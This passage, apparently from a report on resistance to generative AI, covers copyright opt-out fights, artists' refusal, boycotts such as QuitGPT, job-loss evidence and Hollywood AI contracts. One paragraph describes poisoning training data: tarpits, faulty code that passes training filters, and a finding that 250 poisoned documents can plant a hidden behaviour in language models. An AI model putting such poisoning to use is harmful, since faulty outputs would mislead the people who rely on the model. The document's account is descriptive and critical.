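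In the policy brief *The Battle for Data*, Biga (2026) defends the European Union's opt-out rule as a compromise. Developers can analyse works for commercial purposes unless the owners reserve their rights, and copyright still applies to what the models produce. Biga, whose research Meta paid for, also argues that countries with strict rules will lack models suited to their own languages and cultures. Biga acknowledges a trade-off, since easier access to training data means smaller direct benefits for the people who own it.

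Rights holders answer that companies already buy licences when they have to. The Copyright Alliance describes the market for training licences as robust in its brief, and the New York Times' deal with Amazon is one example. In late 2025 Universal Music settled with the song generator Udio, and Warner Music with Suno, in deals that included licences. The market also matters legally. Alsup and Chhabria both declined to count lost training fees as harm. But the New York case falls under a different appeals court, which decided in 1994 that lost fees can count when a workable licensing market exists.

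A company could license training data without negotiating with every owner separately. Radio stations pay a collecting society such as GEMA, which distributes the money, instead of contacting each songwriter before playing a record. Claimants came forward for 91% of the books in the Anthropic settlement, which suggests that administrators can find most owners of registered books. Owners of other work may be harder to find, because books have title pages and publishers, while a drawing that strangers have reposted for ten years may have lost its artist's name.

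An opt-out may also fail to protect that drawing. Many sites opt out through a file that lists the pages scraping programs should avoid, but an illustrator controls only their own site. The same picture may appear on a client's website, in a bookshop's catalogue and in a fan's social media post. An opt-out also comes too late for models that companies have already trained. Biga accepts that the system needs clear, standardised, machine-readable signals. These would help most if they stayed attached to a picture wherever it went, and if companies had to disclose what they used.

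### "Stealing Isn't Innovation"

The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of unions, trade bodies and artists' groups founded in 2023, launched a campaign called "Stealing Isn't Innovation" in January 2026. Around 800 artists, writers, musicians and actors supported it, including Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett and the band R.E.M. They accused technology companies of copying creative work without permission or payment, and presented licensing deals as the responsible alternative. The demand is narrower than the slogan might suggest, since a company could largely meet it by paying for its training data. Record companies and film actors can both support such a campaign, even though they may later disagree about how to divide the fees.

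### The British fight over an opt-out

In December 2024 the British government proposed to let AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Ministers presented this as a way to help AI developers while giving artists more control. On 25 February 2025, the last day of the consultation, more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released a nearly silent album called *Is This What We Want?* Its recordings of empty studios and performance spaces were meant to suggest what the proposal would do to musicians' livelihoods. The twelve track titles form the sentence "The British government must not legalise music theft to benefit AI companies".

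Of those who answered the main consultation questionnaire, 88% wanted companies to need a licence in every case and only 3% backed the government's preferred option. Anyone could respond, and creative organisations urged their members to do so, so these figures are a better measure of the campaign's strength than of public opinion. The House of Lords voted repeatedly for an amendment by the film director Beeban Kidron that would have forced companies to disclose which works they used. The House of Commons removed it each time, and the bill became law without it in June 2025, but the government had to promise a report on copyright and AI.

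The campaigners won their central point on 18 March 2026, when ministers announced that an opt-out was no longer their preferred option. Ministers have not yet chosen a replacement. In a letter of 13 October, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), Caroline Dinenage, the MP who chairs the committee on culture and media, asked which minister was now in charge. She also asked when the government would start a consultation on digital replicas of artists' voices and faces, planned for the summer, and what it was doing to help small creators benefit from collective licences.

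Phelan's petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, gathered more than 10,000 signatures. In it, Phelan asked for a legal duty to disclose the copyrighted works in training data, and added that the request "isn't about rejecting technology". The government replied in August 2026 that it would look at best practice on transparency as part of a wider review, which falls short of a legal duty.

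British copyright law is unchanged for now. A company that trains a commercial model in Britain on copyrighted works generally needs permission, but as Getty found, this requirement does little for artists when the training takes place abroad or the company does not reveal where it happened. Stopping the opt-out kept artists' legal position from getting worse but did not give them a practical way to collect payment.

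A similar argument has since begun in Australia. The government ruled out a copyright exception for AI training in October 2025, but a year later a leaked plan showed it was considering an opt-out, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026). All 23 member organisations of Britain's Creators' Rights Alliance signed a letter against it, according to the alliance's *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026). They have an interest in the outcome because companies could train AI on British works in Australia.

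### What licensing would leave unsolved

If the campaigners won everything they asked for, every AI company would have to disclose its training data, obtain consent and pay. An illustrator could then refuse, and would at least know who had used which pictures. Many artists want that choice and that information regardless of how much they would be paid.

Payments to individual artists might be small. If AI companies paid $1 billion a year for images and a collecting society divided it equally among five billion pictures, each picture would earn 20 cents a year. An illustrator with 500 pictures online would receive $100 a year. The $3,000 for each book in the Anthropic settlement is a poor guide to such fees, because it reflects the damages a court could have awarded for piracy. Fees for new work by well-known artists could be much higher, but artists whom companies can easily do without have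 little bargaining power.

Some of the payment would also go to publishers, record labels and stock agencies. They often own the rights, or have contracts that let them license the work, so consent may be theirs to give. Dinenage told ALCS, a British society that collects royalties for writers, that concern about AI and copyright went far beyond stars such as Elton John and Paul McCartney (*If authors can’t make a living, we will all be poorer*, 2026). Less famous creators are the most likely to have signed away their rights or to lack a lawyer who can check a licence.

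Licensing would do even less to protect artists from competition. Adobe trained the first version of its image generator, Firefly, mainly on its own stock library and on pictures whose copyright had expired. Some contributors complained that they had never expected this use, but an opt-in rule could have met their objection without making the generator much less capable. Even if an illustrator who paints loose watercolour foxes refused consent, a publisher could use such a program to make a similar book cover, because thousands of other artists have painted foxes and copyright does not protect style. Artists who keep their pictures out of the training data by refusing a licence still have to compete with the program, so those who fear for their commissions also need protection in their contracts, or customers who prefer human work.

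## Personal refusal, boycotts and bans on AI-made work

Refusal is a decision not to use generative AI, or not to let AI companies use one's work. People can refuse without waiting for a court ruling or a licensing deal. An illustrator may stop using image generators, take pictures off public websites, or alter them so that models learn poorly from them. A reader may avoid books with AI-made covers. Refusers overlap only partly with the 42% of British adults who told King's College London that they limit their use of AI, because many of those adults do so for practical reasons, such as data security.

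### How artists refuse

*I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews of about an hour each with 15 queer artists in the United States, conducted between March and May 2024. The artists included illustrators, fan-fiction writers and a game designer, and only one made a living mainly from art. Eight had never used generative AI. Nine disliked it, four were neutral and two liked it.

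Many of these artists made things as gifts or for a community of fans, and they felt that generative AI treats art as a product separate from the person who made it. They also objected to training without consent. One compared it to "tracing", which in fan art means copying someone's drawing without permission. Fan artists happily copy templates that others offer for copying, so they object to the lack of consent more than to the copying itself.

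One artist had stopped posting work online and now shared it only "person to person", which keeps it from scraping programs but also from strangers who might enjoy it. Another had seen fan-fiction writers put "do not scrape" requests above their stories, and doubted they would stop anybody. A science-fiction writer would never use AI to write stories but had used it to edit pitch letters. Several artists minded private use much less than use for profit, and some missed the surreal pictures that early image generators produced.

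*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) reports a survey of 378 professionals, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. Most had to provide evidence of their profession, such as a portfolio. Of these 378 respondents, 85% never used generative AI in their work and 99% disliked it. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) treats these figures as a sign of "massive rejection" by the artistic community, but the sample cannot support that. Jiang and colleagues recruited mostly through one author's social network and presented the survey as a study of AI's impact on workplaces, which may have attracted artists with strong complaints, a problem they acknowledge.

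Refusing to use AI can hurt or protect an artist's career, depending on who the artist works for. In the survey, about a third of the artists said that clients or superiors encouraged them to use AI, about a third said they discouraged it, and 32% reported neither. The encouragement came mainly from employers, who expected AI to save time. One artist's former boss had told staff that those who wanted a future in the company had to "embrace Ai". Freelancers' clients were more likely to discourage it because they worried about copyright, quality and reputation. One illustrator said art directors would blacklist anyone caught using AI.

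Even people determined to refuse AI find it hard to avoid. Some clients send artists AI-generated pictures as a starting point for their work. Software companies also add generative features to programs that artists already use, so one designer stopped updating Photoshop. An illustrator gave up Adobe's products entirely, for fear that a client's work would end up as training data.

### Glaze, Nightshade and poisoned data

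Artists who want to keep posting their work can first alter it with Glaze or Nightshade, two free programs that change what a model learns from a picture by making small changes people barely notice. People had downloaded the programs more than 8.8 million times by June 2025, according to TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025).

Glaze is a program meant to stop image models from imitating an artist's style. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the steps. The program measures the artist's style with the kind of numerical features that image models use. It then picks a decoy style, close enough to the artist's to avoid ugly distortions but different enough to mislead a model, and makes a version of the picture in that style. Finally, it adjusts the original so that its features move towards those of the decoy version,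 keeping the visible change below a limit the artist sets. A person still sees a loose watercolour of a fox, but a model trained on the picture may learn a style closer to oil painting.

Nightshade tries to damage a model by making it associate a style or subject with something unrelated, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say*. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that fewer than 100 poisoned images can corrupt the image generator Stable Diffusion XL's output for one prompt.

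Neither Glaze nor Nightshade now offers dependable protection. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns from publicly available examples what the programs' changes to pictures look like, then detects and removes them from other pictures. The University of Cambridge reported that in tests it recognised Nightshade's changes with 99.98% accuracy and effectively removed them. Glaze is also vulnerable because its changes follow patterns that recur from one picture to the next. The researchers presented LightShed as a warning to artists and a call for better tools.

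Better tools would not solve the whole problem, because an artist has to protect a picture before posting it, while a company can keep a copy until someone invents a way to remove the protection. Glaze and Nightshade may still spoil pictures for a company that does not bother to remove it.

Website owners use similar tactics against programs that scrape text and code. A "tarpit" leads the scraper through an endless series of generated pages, while a poisoning service feeds it plausible material containing deliberate mistakes. Zhang and colleagues examined code from one such service, Poison Fountain. They found faults in 66.5% of the samples, but 93.6% passed a public filter for selecting training code, compared with 95.0% of real code.

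Other researchers have found that 250 poisoned documents can plant a hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. That does not show that Poison Fountain has harmed a commercial model, because its mistakes are not designed to trigger one particular behaviour and AI companies may use stricter filters than the public ones. Zhang and colleagues found just one tarpit page in FineWeb, a large public training dataset. If poisoning did work, it would also harm people who use the model, such as a programmer who receives faulty code.

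### Forums, platforms and bans

People who refuse AI often exchange advice on Reddit, a site made up of discussion forums. Zhang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts made in 25 of these forums between November 2022 and June 2026. Fifteen forums opposed AI, four supported it, two hosted debates between the sides and four discussed AI in general. The largest critical forum, r/antiai, received 47,035 posts in its first 15 months.

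The researchers used a language model to identify toxic posts, meaning those rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. They had tested several models and chosen the one that best matched human judgements.

| Forums | Toxic posts | What toxic posts attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 35.6% | AI's opponents, in 67.2% of cases |
| Anti-AI | 29.1% | AI's supporters and users, in 46.5% of cases |
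| Mixed | 24.7% | Both sides about equally |
| General | 4.4% | AI systems and companies, in 67.5% of cases |

The difference between the pro-AI and anti-AI forums was not statistically significant, so the study is not evidence that either side is ruder. Members of forums about this dispute are also unlikely to be typical of critics or supporters elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues also found 3,312 posts about practical steps against AI. In the forums devoted to the dispute, more than half of these posts were about scraping or training data, and many recommended or discussed Glaze and Nightshade. Some posts recommended Cara, the portfolio site that filters out AI images. Within a given forum, people who posted about practical steps were less likely than others to post toxic content.

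Organisations that produce creative work or software can also ban AI for all their contributors. In April 2024 the council of Gentoo, a volunteer project that develops a version of the Linux operating system, banned contributions made with the help of AI language tools. Gentoo's reasons were that generated code might infringe copyright, that reviewers would have to check plausible but faulty work, and that the AI industry raised ethical concerns, including its use of energy and water and its effect on workers. The council said it could reconsider if someone presented a tool without these problems.

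At New York Comic Con in 2025, DC Comics president Jim Lee said that the publisher would "not support AI-generated storytelling or artwork", according to Undark's *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer*. His reason was that AI does not dream or feel, and only aggregates art. A model trained entirely on licensed pictures might overcome one of Gentoo's objections, but would not overcome Lee's. Lee promised the ban only for as long as he and a fellow executive, Anne DePies, were in charge.

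Both bans are hard to enforce because editors and reviewers often cannot tell how someone made a picture or a piece of code. The bans also differ in scope. Gentoo's rule covers any assistance from an AI language tool, whereas Lee's statement leaves unclear whether an artist could use AI to extend the background of a hand-drawn page.

### The QuitGPT boycott

The best-known consumer boycott, QuitGPT, targets one company, OpenAI. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports that activists started it after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political fund supporting President Trump. At that stage, about 17,000 people had pledged on the campaign's website to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

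The boycott grew much larger at the end of February 2026. Anthropic refused to give the US Department of Defense unrestricted access to its models, and within hours OpenAI agreed to supply its own for use on classified networks. QuitGPT claimed that the deal would allow mass surveillance and "killer robots", while Sam Altman said the department had shown "a deep respect for safety". By 2 March the campaign claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*). It later raised the figure to 2.5 million, and by June to four million.

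These figures do not show how many people cancelled. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that the 2.5 million included people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott. The four million came from website signatures, social media share counts and app data, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026), so the campaign may have counted some people more than once. The article *Raving Against the Machine* nevertheless credits QuitGPT with mobilising over four million people to cancel subscriptions, which would have been up to 8% of the more than 50 million individual subscribers OpenAI reported in February.

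Figures from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, give a better idea of the immediate effect. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in one day, on Saturday 28 February. Deletions may have started from a low level, however. If one user in 10,000 deleted the app on Friday, about four in 10,000 did so on Saturday. The number of Americans using the app each day fell by 13% that Saturday but was soon only 2% below the previous week's level.

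Anthropic gained more visibly when its chatbot, Claude, overtook ChatGPT in Apple's US App Store (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*). On 2 March, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time, though ChatGPT's audience on phones was still 60 times larger than Claude's.

ChatGPT kept growing in the following months. In February it had more than 900 million weekly users, including more than 50 million individual subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. By December it had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Any lasting loss of customers was small compared with the number who joined, though ChatGPT might have grown faster without the boycott.

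QuitGPT's organisers deliberately kept their demand limited. According to Resist and Unsubscribe, a wider campaign against technology subscriptions, the organisers argue that the most effective boycotts in history were "narrow and easy". QuitGPT therefore recommends other chatbots, including Claude and Google's Gemini. Switching to Claude addresses an objection to OpenAI's military contract, but not the grievance of a novelist whose book Anthropic downloaded from a pirate site.

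In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) urges the public to go much further and boycott the whole technology, arguing that AI companies are taking grave risks without public consent. Such a boycott is harder to join because people cannot simply replace one chatbot with another.

### How labels change the ratings of identical work

Customers who avoid AI-made work care about how it was made as well as how good it is. Experiments can separate these concerns by showing everyone the same work and changing only what they are told about its origin.

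Raj and colleagues (2025) ran 16 experiments on creative writing, with 27,491 participants. People rated the same text lower when they believed that AI had produced it. Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) showed people only AI-generated pictures but randomly labelled some as human-made. People generally preferred those.

Luccioni and LaCroix call academic research on how people perceive AI art inconclusive because the results vary with the audience and the medium. This does not necessarily conflict with the label experiments, since people may like an AI-made picture when they don't know its origin and think less of it once they find out.

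People may still buy AI-made work that they rate lower. A customer may slightly prefer a human-made birthday card but buy the AI-made one because it costs half as much. Luccioni and LaCroix mention a fully AI-generated Chinese film that failed at the box office in October 2026, but human-made films often fail too. Some artists report a benefit. One illustrator in Jiang and colleagues' survey said the spread of AI art had brought in more customers who valued handmade work.

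The label experiments also help explain why disclosing AI use causes conflict. If people value work less when it carries an AI label, sellers have a reason to leave the label off. Customers and other artists then start looking for signs of AI themselves.

### Accusations of using AI

In December 2022 moderators of Reddit's largest art forum banned the illustrator Ben Moran because they thought one of Moran's paintings looked AI-made. Moran offered to show them the working files. A moderator replied that it made no difference and told Moran to find a different style.

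Several of the artists Taylor and colleagues interviewed in 2024 checked suspicious pictures for malformed hands. One already doubted that people could always spot AI images, and newer image generators make fewer such mistakes. Some artists now record themselves drawing to prove they didn't use AI. One respondent to the professional survey did this after seeing artists falsely accuse others who also opposed AI. Artists who refuse to use AI can therefore still be suspected of using it, and may have to do extra work to show they didn't.

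Writers have lost book deals, places on prize lists and jobs over suspicions that they used AI, according to Luccioni and LaCroix, who draw on press reports. They say the accusations have disproportionately affected Black and other nonwhite authors, and that newcomers without a recognisable style are also at greater risk. Software for detecting AI-written text can make this worse, as early studies found it biased against people writing in a non-native language. OpenAI withdrew its own detector because it was too inaccurate.

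Even a fairly accurate AI detector can wrongly flag many people when most entrants are honest. Suppose 1,000 people enter a writing competition that bans AI, and 50 of them use it. A detector that catches 90% of the AI-written entries and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 45 entrants who used AI and about 48 who didn't, so an organiser who disqualifies everyone flagged will punish more honest writers than dishonest ones.

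Some accusations of AI use are correct, and artists have good reason to object when someone sells a generated picture as a painting. But the punishment can still be unfair. An animator who used AI for a minor effect has done something different from a person who faked a whole portfolio, and neither deserves abuse.

It is unclear how common such harassment is. Zhang and colleagues found 12 posts about harassment or pressure in pro-AI forums. Seven described harassment by AI's opponents, and five proposed action against those opponents, such as reporting them to Reddit or organising votes against them. Forums critical of AI had 13 such posts, five of which described concrete tactics, such as reporting AI images as spam. These numbers are too small to compare the two sides, and the keyword search missed most actions that did not involve a named tool.

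### Whether refusal changes anything

Critics of refusal argue that it is ineffective and may be harmful. In Undark, the scientists Cristopher Moore and C. Brandon Ogbunu compare calls to avoid AI with abstinence-only sex education, which did not prevent teenage pregnancies. They think billions of people will use AI anyway, and that those who avoid it will be less able to recognise its faults. They also argue that poorer communities would lose access to tools that privileged people already use. Moore and Ogbunu want people to learn how AI works and demand control over it.

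This is a good argument against telling everyone to abstain, but a weaker one against individuals who choose to abstain. Some people who refuse to use the tools know them well. One illustrator in the professional survey had tested early versions of Midjourney and stopped after learning that its makers had used artists' work without permission. People can also study AI, or campaign for laws to control it, without using it to make pictures.

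Some technology executives object that critics of AI act against their own views. TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026) quotes Cyrus Beschloss, the head of the company Verb, as saying that people who call themselves anti-AI are "using it". Surveys show that many critics do use AI, but a person who uses a chatbot can still want its maker to pay for training data.

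One person's refusal has almost no effect on an AI company. If an illustrator removes 500 pictures from a training set of five billion, the set loses one picture in ten million. The illustrator may benefit more, because a model trained on few of their pictures will probably be worse at imitating their work on request. Removal works only if the illustrator takes the pictures down before a company copies them and no copies remain on other people's websites.

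Refusal has more influence when it comes from people whose decisions affect others. An art director who won't hire illustrators who use AI changes which skills are worth learning, and a convention that bans AI images reserves its customers for people who make their own images. Users can also sway a company that depends on them if enough of them object. DeviantArt's users, for example, persuaded the company to exclude their art from AI training by default. OpenAI is much harder to influence this way because new users quickly replace the ones who leave.

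Many people who refuse to use AI have moral reasons that don't depend on whether refusing changes anything. Someone who believes that a model was built on theft, for example, may not want to benefit from it. One of the queer artists felt guilty after using ChatGPT once, to explain a technical concept, and called it "almost a type of betrayal to my values". A hobbyist can refuse freely, and a freelancer with loyal customers can refuse at little risk, but an employee whose boss demands AI may be able to refuse only if colleagues do the same.

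## Jobs: fears, evidence and union bargaining

Workers fear losing their jobs to AI, which is one of the most widely shared worries about the technology. It is much less certain how many people have already lost work to it. Workers who cannot refuse AI individually have sometimes won limits on its use through strikes and union contracts.

### What people expect

Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults in June 2026 whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years. Seventy-one percent expected fewer, up from 64% in August 2024, while 5% expected more, 10% expected little difference and 14% were unsure. The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73% over the same period (McClain and Park). Because the question covers 20 years, people who expect losses next year and people who expect them in the 2040s give the same answer.

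King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) describes April 2026 surveys of 2,000 members of the British public (1,215 of them workers), 1,000 university students and 506 senior business decision-makers.

| Group | Worried about the economic impact of AI job losses | Expect AI to eliminate far more jobs than it creates | Expect losses fast enough to cause civil unrest |
|---|---|---|---|
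| Public | 69% | 57% | 22% |
| Workers | 69% | 54% | 23% |
| Students | 68% | 55% | 34% |
| Employers | 63% | 37% | 10% |

Employers worry almost as much as workers, but 49% of them think AI will create at least as many jobs as it eliminates, compared with 17% of the public. Employers know their own plans best, though managers who have bought AI tools also have a reason to believe that the tools help staff. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that 22% of employers, and 29% of large organisations, had already made roles redundant or reduced hiring because of AI.

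Workers are less anxious about their own jobs. In the same survey, 38% were worried that AI would replace them and 55% were not. The two results are compatible. In *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs forecast. If it is right, ten in every 11 workers will keep their jobs, but the economy could still have a serious unemployment problem. Graduates were more worried about their own jobs than other workers (45% against 34%), which makes sense because chatbots mainly do office work.

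### Layoffs, missing hires and lower fees

Suppose three design studios each start using AI for work that two illustrators used to do. The first lays off two employees and announces that AI has replaced them. The second waits until two people leave and never advertises their jobs. The third has always used freelancers and now offers them half the old fee to tidy up AI-generated pictures.

Only the first studio's job losses appear in a count of AI layoffs. The jobs lost at the second may appear as a gap between actual employment and the level predicted from past growth. The third studio's freelancers still have work, so their loss shows up only in data on fees and earnings. Each measure misses most of what the others capture, but adding them together would count some losses twice.

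Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That averages about 5,000 a month, while US employers have typically laid off or dismissed well over a million people a month in recent years. The count excludes hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. In June, Goldman used a model to estimate AI's net effect at about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in the affected industries, more than twice the monthly layoff average.

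A company's explanation for a layoff may also be wrong, since executives may prefer to credit automation when the real problem is weak sales. Other companies cut staff to pay for AI, so people lose their jobs even if no program can do their work. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks layoff announcements, said in April that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, the money for those jobs was going to AI. By the firm's count, employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 planned cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. AI did not become far less capable over the summer, so the monthly figure probably reflects a few large announcements and changes in the reasons companies give.

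The Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and RAISE US found that the United States now has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the growth trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. The researchers concluded that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place" (quoted in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

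The decline has been measured, but the Burning Glass researchers' estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs depends on the trend they chose. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* uses growth from 2015 to 2019, when a slightly different group of white-collar industries expanded by 1.9% a year, and finds a shortfall twice as large. A small change in the assumed growth rate is enough to produce a gap of this size. Thirty million jobs growing at 1.9% a year become 34.2 million after seven years, while at 1.2% they become 32.6 million, a difference of 1.6 million.

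Evidence on freelancers is older and covers fewer people. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied the online marketplace Upwork before and after the release of ChatGPT. Compared with freelancers in less exposed fields, those who offered writing services won about 2% fewer contracts and earned about 5% less. A strong record did not protect freelancers from these losses. The study covers only the first months after the release, and today's models can do far more of a writer's or illustrator's work.

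In early 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members about generative AI. About a quarter of the illustrators and over a third of the translators who replied said they had already lost work because of it. Members who had lost work had more reason to answer, so the true shares may have been lower.

### How much of this did AI cause?

The Burning Glass researchers caution that AI may not fully explain the missing jobs. Companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and higher interest rates made expansion more expensive. The timing supports their caution, because white-collar employment began to fall in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies had reorganised their work around it.

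Low hiring across the economy also hurts young people most, because they need a first job. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* treats low hiring as a major cause of the weak market for new graduates, and notes that the information sector, supposedly among the most exposed to AI, employs only 2.3% of young graduates. But that figure understates graduates' exposure to AI, since banks, shops and hospitals also employ programmers and marketing staff.

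Comparisons between similar workers are more informative than national totals. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites an August 2026 Stanford study that put employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI about 19% below its expected level. The Burning Glass researchers found that the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% lower than usual in industries that use AI widely, but had hardly changed across the economy. A general slump in hiring would not by itself explain that difference.

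Call centres are another useful test because chatbots do much of the same work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* estimates that worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after not doing so in any of the previous 62. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment moved in step with other white-collar employment until ChatGPT's release. Since then it has stalled or declined, while other white-collar employment has kept growing. High interest rates should have affected both, so this difference is stronger evidence that AI is responsible than the decline alone, though companies may have had other reasons to spend less on customer service.

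In the middle-income countries, only about 11% of call centre workers who changed jobs moved to better-paid roles such as technical support or software. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

Yet the Philippines, which has one of the world's largest outsourcing industries, is still adding jobs. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) puts the industry's workforce at about 1.9 million in 2025. This is consistent with the global decline, because the industry also does accounting, programming and other back-office work, and one country can gain jobs while others lose them. AI may even help the Philippines gain jobs. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that lower language barriers make it easier to trade labour between countries. A call-centre worker in Ohio could then lose a job to a Filipino who uses AI, without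 changing the global total.

AI is also creating work. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has risen 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from this figure would be misleading, because the layoffs are a count of announcements and the construction figure is an estimate relative to a trend. The construction jobs are temporary, and few laid-off graphic designers can retrain as electricians and move to another state for work.

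In August, Goldman concluded that AI's effects on employment were visible but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). The occupations in its latest analysis include marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. The data therefore support an illustrator who blames AI for lost commissions more than someone who blames it for unemployment in general. Goldman's economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved layoffs from automation for recessions, so current figures are a weaker guide to the future.

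### The Hollywood strikes of 2023

The Writers Guild of America, the union for film and television writers, was about to negotiate a new contract when ChatGPT appeared. According to Written By, the guild's magazine, studios were already trying to give more work to fewer writers, and AI could make this easier. Guild members struck for 148 days in 2023. Actors in SAG-AFTRA struck for 118 days the same year and won the union's first protections on AI. Both strikes were also about pay, especially from streaming.

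The writers' 2023 contract limits how studios can use AI but does not ban it. Suppose a studio has a chatbot produce a rough script and hires a writer to fix it. Without a rule, the studio could call the job a rewrite, pay less for it and give the writer a smaller credit. Under the contract, the chatbot's text does not count as literary material, so it cannot reduce the writer's pay or credit. The studio must also disclose that AI produced the text, and it cannot require writers to use AI. These rules remove much of the studio's financial reason to start with an AI draft.

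The contract did not settle whether studios may use members' scripts to train models. The guild kept the right to argue that this is prohibited, but the studios did not agree that it is. The rules on pay and credit do not guarantee that a studio will hire any particular number of writers, but Rutgers University notes that another clause set minimum staff numbers for writers' rooms, the teams that develop television series.

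Actors were more worried about digital replicas, copies of a performer's face, body or voice that software can use to generate new performances. A studio could scan an extra for one day's pay and then put the replica in the background of many scenes. The 2023 contract required informed consent and payment for replicas. Under SAG-AFTRA's 2025 commercials contract, for example, the producer must describe the intended use to the performer in reasonably specific terms at least 48 hours in advance, and the performer must agree in writing, according to ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025). This prevents a producer from hiding a broad permission in the small print, but it gives less protection to an actor who needs the work and fears that refusing will cost them the part.

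### The video game strike and the 2026 contracts

Video game performers went on strike in July 2024, mainly over AI, and suspended the strike in June 2025. Besides recording voices, many wear sensors that capture their movements for animated characters. One dispute was over whether AI protections would cover all of these movement performers, whose faces and voices players may never see or hear. In July 2025, the performers approved a contract that required consent and disclosure for digital replicas of them. It also let them suspend their consent during a strike, so that companies could not use the replicas to generate new material.

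Requiring consent for replicas does not protect actors from synthetic performers, which are characters that generative AI creates without copying any particular person. Producers need nobody's permission to create such a character, but it can still take an actor's part. RightsTech's *SAG-AFTRA Members Approve Four-Year Deal With AI Terms and Pension Merger* (2026) reports that the union's 2026 contract with the studios lets producers use a synthetic performer only if it brings "significant additional value" compared with a live actor or that actor's replica. The union argues that this will limit synthetic performers to a handful of unusual cases.

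TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the two sides did not agree on a definition of "significant additional value", so its meaning will depend on arbitrators' rulings. The union can seek more in damages than a human actor would have earned. Without that provision, breaking the rule might be worth the risk. If damages were capped at the $20,000 an actor would have earned, a studio with an even chance of losing would expect to pay $10,000 in damages, plus the cost of the synthetic performer. Members approved the contract with more than 91% of the vote, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

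The writers gained less in 2026. Their new contract keeps all the protections of 2023, according to the Writers Guild of America's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*, but The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the guild's summary fairly light on AI. The contract runs until May 2030, a year longer than usual. A four-year contract gives writers stable terms but also commits them to rules negotiated before anyone knows what AI will be able to do in 2029. The law firm Jackson Lewis notes that the year's entertainment contracts include ways for unions and companies to discuss new developments, which partly addresses this problem.

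These contracts bind only the companies that sign them, and they depend on writers and actors being able to stop production together. Most illustrators and translators are freelancers, and American competition law generally prevents independent contractors from agreeing on fees as employees can through a union. They can ask for AI clauses in their own contracts, but a publisher can easily hire someone who does not.

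### Why jobs had not become a party issue

People without a union might look to politicians instead. In the King's survey, 53% of the British public supported a tax on companies that replace workers with AI to fund retraining, and the same share wanted the government to guarantee retraining. Yet parties in Europe and the United States had said little about the subject. To investigate why, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran an experiment on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024 (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026).

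Participants first answered questions about AI and automation. Some then read one of three short statements by a fictitious politician, while a control group read nothing. The politician promised higher productivity and new jobs in the optimistic version, warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions in the pessimistic version, and did both in the balanced version. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three real Change.org petitions, written to match the statements.

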